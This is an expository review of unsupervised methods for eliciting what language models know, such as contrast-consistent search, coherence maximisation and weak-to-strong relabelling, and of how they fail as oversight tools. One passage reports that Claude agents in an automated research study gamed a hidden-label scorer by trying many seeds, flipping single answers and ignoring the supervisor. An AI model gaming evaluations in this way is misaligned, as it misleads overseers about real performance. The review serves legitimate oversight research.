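"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" added distracting features to film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When each review ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the unsupervised methods classified sentiment no better than chance. Many of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes instead predicted the random word perfectly. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character, Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. Probes fitted with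 correct labels still worked, so sentiment remained decodable even though the unsupervised methods had selected the wrong feature.

Another test more closely resembles the case of a biased rater. The prompt explained that Alice classifies texts correctly except those about companies, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and nearly half of them reproduced her errors on company texts while classifying other topics well. The top principal component was less affected in this case.

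Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect other methods too. Representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe helps a language model predict their writing. These beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a method with more consistency requirements might still recover a simulated person's view. The human simulator is therefore a risk even for a method that uses no human labels. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that only a few features would behave like truth. An earlier reply to this worry relied on that assumption, proposing that people could list the features and pick the right one.

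Extra requirements could still exclude some errors. For example, requiring paraphrases to get the same answer would exclude the negation rule, but not a false belief that raters apply to every wording.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) restates CCS so that the best directions can be calculated exactly. This version performed similarly to the original, and its results no longer depended on random starting weights. But the directions it finds can still track Alice's opinion rather than the truth.

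### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the search for a direction with a search for a whole set of labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives each possible labelling D of the dataset a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{contradictions}.$$

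The first term sums the probabilities the model assigns to each label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. This sum is high when all the labels seem to follow one idea that the model recognises. The second term counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled correct.

For example, a model might have to label four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. One claim in each pair must be true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. For a model that has a concept of harmlessness, the most natural combination will be the one that favours honesty and correct code, because each of these labels makes the other more likely.

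Trying every labelling is impossible for a real dataset, so the algorithm improves one step at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives for the conflicting pair and keep the one with the best score.
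4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time.

The last step lets the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, T begins at 10, so the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, that chance is about 2%.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on the labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

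| Task | Coherent labels | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 63.0 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's judgement) | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) | not reported |

People identified the male blogger only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability to do this better than the available raters could. Training examples labelled by those raters did not recover that ability.

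Part of the reason seems to be the kind of error left in the coherent labels. The models did worse with equally accurate labels made by flipping correct ones at random. The errors in the coherent labels probably follow the model's own understanding of the task. That makes the labels easy to learn from, but it also means the method recovers the model's concept of a correct answer, which may differ from the one people intended.

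A test with poems shows this limit. The researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which was better. The method scored no better than chance. Ordinary labels would have revealed the preference quickly. By ignoring human labels, the method avoids the raters' mistakes but also loses information about what the raters want.

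Describing the intended point of view can restore some of that information. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the method to the values of particular groups, such as the typical survey answers of people from a given country. Accuracy on one opinion survey was 71.7% with the resulting labels as examples in the prompt, compared with 71.2% with real labels. But there was no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and performance fell for Brazil, so describing a point of view helps only if the model represents it accurately enough.

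The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled by the method and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model scored them, so the comparison does not show which assistant was more often correct.

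### Combining two imperfect opinions

Weak labels contain useful information, but copying them also repeats their errors. Bayes' rule can combine them with the strong model's own predictions. This requires a noise model, which specifies how often the supervisor errs, and a prior, which is the strong model's probability before conditioning on the label.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time whatever the true answer, and says "no". The strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Then

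$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{label "no"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79.$$

The student now trains on a label of 0.79 instead of 0. If its prior had been 0.6, the label would have been 0.39, which is closer to the supervisor's "no" than to "yes".

A single error rate can mislead when errors are systematic. Under the negation rule, the label "contradicts" gives no information about whether a hypothesis with a negation word follows. A noise model that included the rule would leave the prior of 0.6 unchanged, and the new label would favour the correct answer. The model that assumes labels are 70% accurate lowers the prior to 0.39, which restores the error.

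Letting the error rates vary with the input would solve this, but the weak labels alone cannot determine those rates. The strong model's prior has to supply the missing information, so the result depends on how accurate that prior is. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor and the strong model make mistakes independently. If they tend to fail on the same questions, the calculation overstates how much evidence their agreement provides.

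### A search run by AI agents

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods of this kind. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chat answers people preferred.

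Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) explains several of the methods the agents found.

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Favour weak labels that agree with a CCS probe, then adjust the student until its answers are confident and do not depend on the order of the two options | 0.93 |
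| Relabel the data using a noise model and the strong model's prior | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
| Train first on the supervisor's most confident labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Soften the labels of examples that the student makes little progress on | 0.62 |

The method at the top also decides which end of the CCS direction means "better" by choosing the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. This works as long as the supervisor is right more often than wrong.

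The relabelling method extends the calculation above. It prompts the strong model about each pair, using several wordings and both orders, and takes the average answer as the prior. It lets the supervisor's error rates depend on the supervisor's confidence, the stability of the strong model's answers and whether the two agree. The method fits these rates to the weak labels, computes new labels and trains the student on them. The student's predictions then help to re-estimate the error rates, and the cycle repeats once.

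Some of these methods would probably retain a simple systematic error. The third, for example, gives higher scores to labels that a linear probe can predict from the strong model's activations and that similar examples share. The negation rule produces labels that are very easy to predict, so its wrong labels could score highly.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code. Another reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor code result to that method's heavy reliance on the strong model's initial answers, which were much weaker for code. They also tried the relabelling method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to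 correct many labels, though the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

The methods used no correct labels, but the agents relied on such labels to find them. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from hidden correct labels. Without those labels, nobody could have told the method that scored 0.97 from one that scored 0.23. Some agents exploited the scores by trying many random seeds and keeping the best-scoring one, or by changing a single answer to see whether the score rose. On the maths task, one agent ignored the supervisor because the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected gaming. The results on maths and code are better evidence than the 0.97, since the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks.

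### Three conditions that break these methods

Most of the successes so far come from datasets where truth is prominent, true and false cases are about equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) removed these advantages one at a time. It tested CCS, the top principal component, and a variant of internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples guided by its own earlier labels. It also tested probes trained with correct labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. None of the methods was reliable under all three conditions.

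Methods that don't use trusted labels can pick up prominent features other than truth. In one test, a model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When the prompt included a professor's preference for one randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

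Features that were not deliberately planted can also mislead these methods. One prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking site were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components instead of relying on one. Describing the target clearly in the prompt was therefore not enough to select it.

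**Unbalanced data.** CCS and the top principal component did much worse when all the maths solutions used for training were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the solutions were wrong, these probes did as well as with balanced data or better. The step that removes the effect of the last word can explain the first result. Suppose true statements have the value 1 along the direction for truth, and false ones −1. If every solution is correct, every version ending in "true" has the value 1, so subtracting their average leaves 0 and removes the signal along with the effect of the word. But by the same reasoning, the probes should also have failed when every solution was wrong, so the explanation is incomplete.

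A more realistic test used lists of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75 at detecting the malicious lists. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Rare failures are the cases an overseer most wants to find, but balancing the training data would require already knowing which examples are failures.

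**Questions without a determinate answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as one on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the political claims scores in the middle. They measured this by the share of the variance in all scores that comes from variation within the maths scores:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(M)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2}.$$

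M and P are the scores for maths and politics, and μ_M and μ_P are their averages. If the averages are equal and the politics scores are spread a fifth as widely as the maths scores, the measure is 0.5 / 0.52 = 0.96. If both sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 0.5. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 0.6 on this measure, including some that ranked the maths solutions well.

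The methods failed in different ways. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that some purely unsupervised methods learned to tell maths from politics. The repeated relabelling method ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. Labels that follow one political outlook are very coherent, so the method doesn't penalise them.

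Combining many probes, or adding correct labels from the easy task, sometimes helped but did not solve any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning methods such as the confidence loss. That loss would probably be overconfident too, because it turns every leaning into a definite answer, even when the question has no definite answer.

### Checks that need few or no correct labels

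These failures are easy to miss because the numbers available during training look the same as they would if the method had found the target. A CCS probe that has learned political leaning can have a low loss, and labels that follow a false belief can predict one another well. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The method's failures would be just as hard to notice, possibly until one caused serious harm.

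Researchers can partly check a method for recovering the target by adding a feature that should not matter. For example, if they add a random opinion to each prompt in a balanced yes/no task, the method's answers should agree with that opinion about half the time. Much higher agreement reveals a problem without any correct labels. This check only covers the distractions researchers think to test, and a method that ignores an added opinion might still follow a bias already present in the data.

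Comparing a method's answers to paraphrases gives a minimum for its error rate. If the method gives different answers to two sentences with the same meaning, at least one answer is wrong. The error rate over all the sentences is therefore at least half the share of pairs with conflicting answers. This check could expose the negation rule, but it misses any mistake that the method makes on both sentences in a pair.

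Comparing different methods has a similar weakness. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Farquhar and colleagues also found that three reasonable wordings of a prompt led to clearly different accuracies on questions about common misconceptions. Without correct labels, there was no principled way to choose the best wording.

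Researchers can also test a method on a similar task whose answers they know. Canavan and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that share the difficulties of the intended use, such as rare positive cases or a strong political slant. A good result on a balanced maths dataset is weak evidence that the method would detect a rare attack.

Experts may still be able to settle a few questions if they have a lot of time. It makes sense to spend that time on questions where two methods disagree, because exactly one of two conflicting answers to a yes/no question is right. If the methods differ on 50 questions out of 5,000, checking 20 of those 50 would give a good idea of which method is better, whereas 20 questions chosen at random from the full set would probably include none of them. Experts would still need to check a random sample of the other 4,950, since both methods may have picked up the same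 error.
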